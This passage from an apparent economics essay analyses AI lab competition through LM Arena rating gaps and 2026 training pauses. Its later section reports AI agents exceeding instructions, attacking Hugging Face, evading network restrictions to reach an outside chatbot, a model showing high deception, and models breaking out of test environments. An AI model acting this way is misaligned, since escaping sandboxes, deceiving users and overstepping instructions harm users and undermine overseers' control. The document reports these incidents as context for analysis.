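Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions when a developer's highest-rated model changed. They compared the new model with the old one in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and measured how far the old model had trailed the best rival in each. Developers improved more in categories where they had trailed by more, with each extra 10 points of gap associated with 4.8 points more improvement (coefficient 0.48, standard error 0.12). The estimate controls for each developer's usual progress in a category and for changes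 that affected all developers in that category in the same quarter. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

### Catching up or returning to normal?

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern without any response to rivals. If chance variation in the votes makes a model's mathematics rating 10 points too low, the gap to the best rival looks 10 points too wide and the next model's improvement looks 10 points too large, so the measured gap and the measured improvement rise together.

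Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the margins of error that LM Arena publishes, which reduced the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. As a further check, they randomly split 116,257 contests from spring and summer 2025 into two halves and rated each model separately on each half. Any apparent improvement between the halves must be due to chance, because the models are the same.

| Comparison | Coefficient |
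|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.48 |
| Releases in 2025 only | 0.46 |
| Releases in 2026 only | 0.85 |
| Different categories within the same release | 0.95 |
| Same models rated twice, so chance alone | 0.10 |

Errors in the votes are therefore too small to explain the result. But a model can also have a real weakness that is partly accidental, for example because a training method worked badly for mathematics. The developer's next model will probably be closer to its normal standard even if it ignores its rivals. Correcting the ratings for voting errors doesn't remove this regression to the mean, because the weakness is real. The analysis may also exaggerate the regression, because each developer's normal standard is the mean of only about nine releases on average. When one release falls below that mean, the others must on the whole lie above it.

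Another calculation by Raman and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They predicted the new model's rating from the old model's rating and the best rival's rating separately. When the old model was 10 points weaker than usual, the new one was only about 3.6 points weaker. But a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. If the rival's rating was 10 points higher, the new model's was an estimated 0.8 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points lower to 1.5 points higher.

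Developers made large improvements after a gap grew because their own model was weak, but not after it grew because a rival's model was strong. This gives little support to the idea that labs respond to rivals' breakthroughs. Raman and colleagues suggest that weak areas may be easier to improve, and they don't claim that competition caused the pattern. Ratings also measure results rather than effort, so a lab could work much harder after a rival's release without that showing in its next model's rating.

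The same study found that the frontier has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. Leading developers releasing several models each could explain some of this narrowing, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold. Use on OpenRouter spread across more developers over roughly the same period.

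Crowding is the opposite of increasing dominance, in which the leader pulls further away. Crowding would also be surprising in the one-step model if competition had become fiercer without copying becoming easier, because level firms should then spend less time level. But votes may overstate the convergence, because once most models answer everyday questions well, voters may struggle to tell them apart even if one is much better at difficult research or long programming tasks.

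### Holding back under pressure

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI slowed down several times when a simple racing model would have predicted that it would speed up. It was behind Anthropic in revenue, close to it in capability, and preparing to go public.

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI first paused training in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources from frontier training to safety by August. On 25 September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after further incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions. The company said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

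The second pause set back OpenAI's training. It followed a test on 20 September in which an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI decided to abandon the paused training run and begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal.

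On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain said it showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

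Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position as well as delaying its next release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was one point behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in late October. GPT-6.1 might have put OpenAI in first place for some weeks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team this close to the front has a strong reason to cut safety, and in a preemption game it should release as soon as it can.

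OpenAI kept competing, though. It released three GPT-6 models in the same month as the second pause, and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by mid-November. Its caution delayed a release by a month or two, but there was no sign that it had given up trying to lead.

Profit could also explain some of this restraint. Customers have little use for an agent that deceives them, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump. Siegler mentions other suspected motives for the labs' pauses, including keeping out competitors, controlling spending before selling shares and coping with a shortage of computing power. The last is plausible for OpenAI, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers.

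The lab leaders' calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence against racing than the pauses. Firms in a costly race should want everyone to slow down together, as Hassabis and Amodei said in January, and each may still race if the others do. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and Amodei also called for slower development. Siddiqui notes that agreement on a pause could be difficult. Trump made government enforcement less likely when he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", which he believed would help China.

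A unilateral pause is different because the lab that pauses makes a sacrifice even if no other lab follows. Anthropic may have made a similar sacrifice while it was ahead. The same Chinese newspaper article reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and froze some training after its models broke out of test environments. No other account confirms those details.

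If the report is right, the leader and a close rival each slowed some of their work after their own accidents, not after a change in the gap. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule offers one explanation. An accident can raise a lab's estimate of the hazard rate, so further progress must be more profitable to justify the risk. But firms in that model stop for good, and OpenAI's pauses were temporary. OpenAI's pauses are closer to those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm waits for safety research to catch up. In that paper's cooperative equilibrium, though, only the leader waits, while the laggard continues at full speed.
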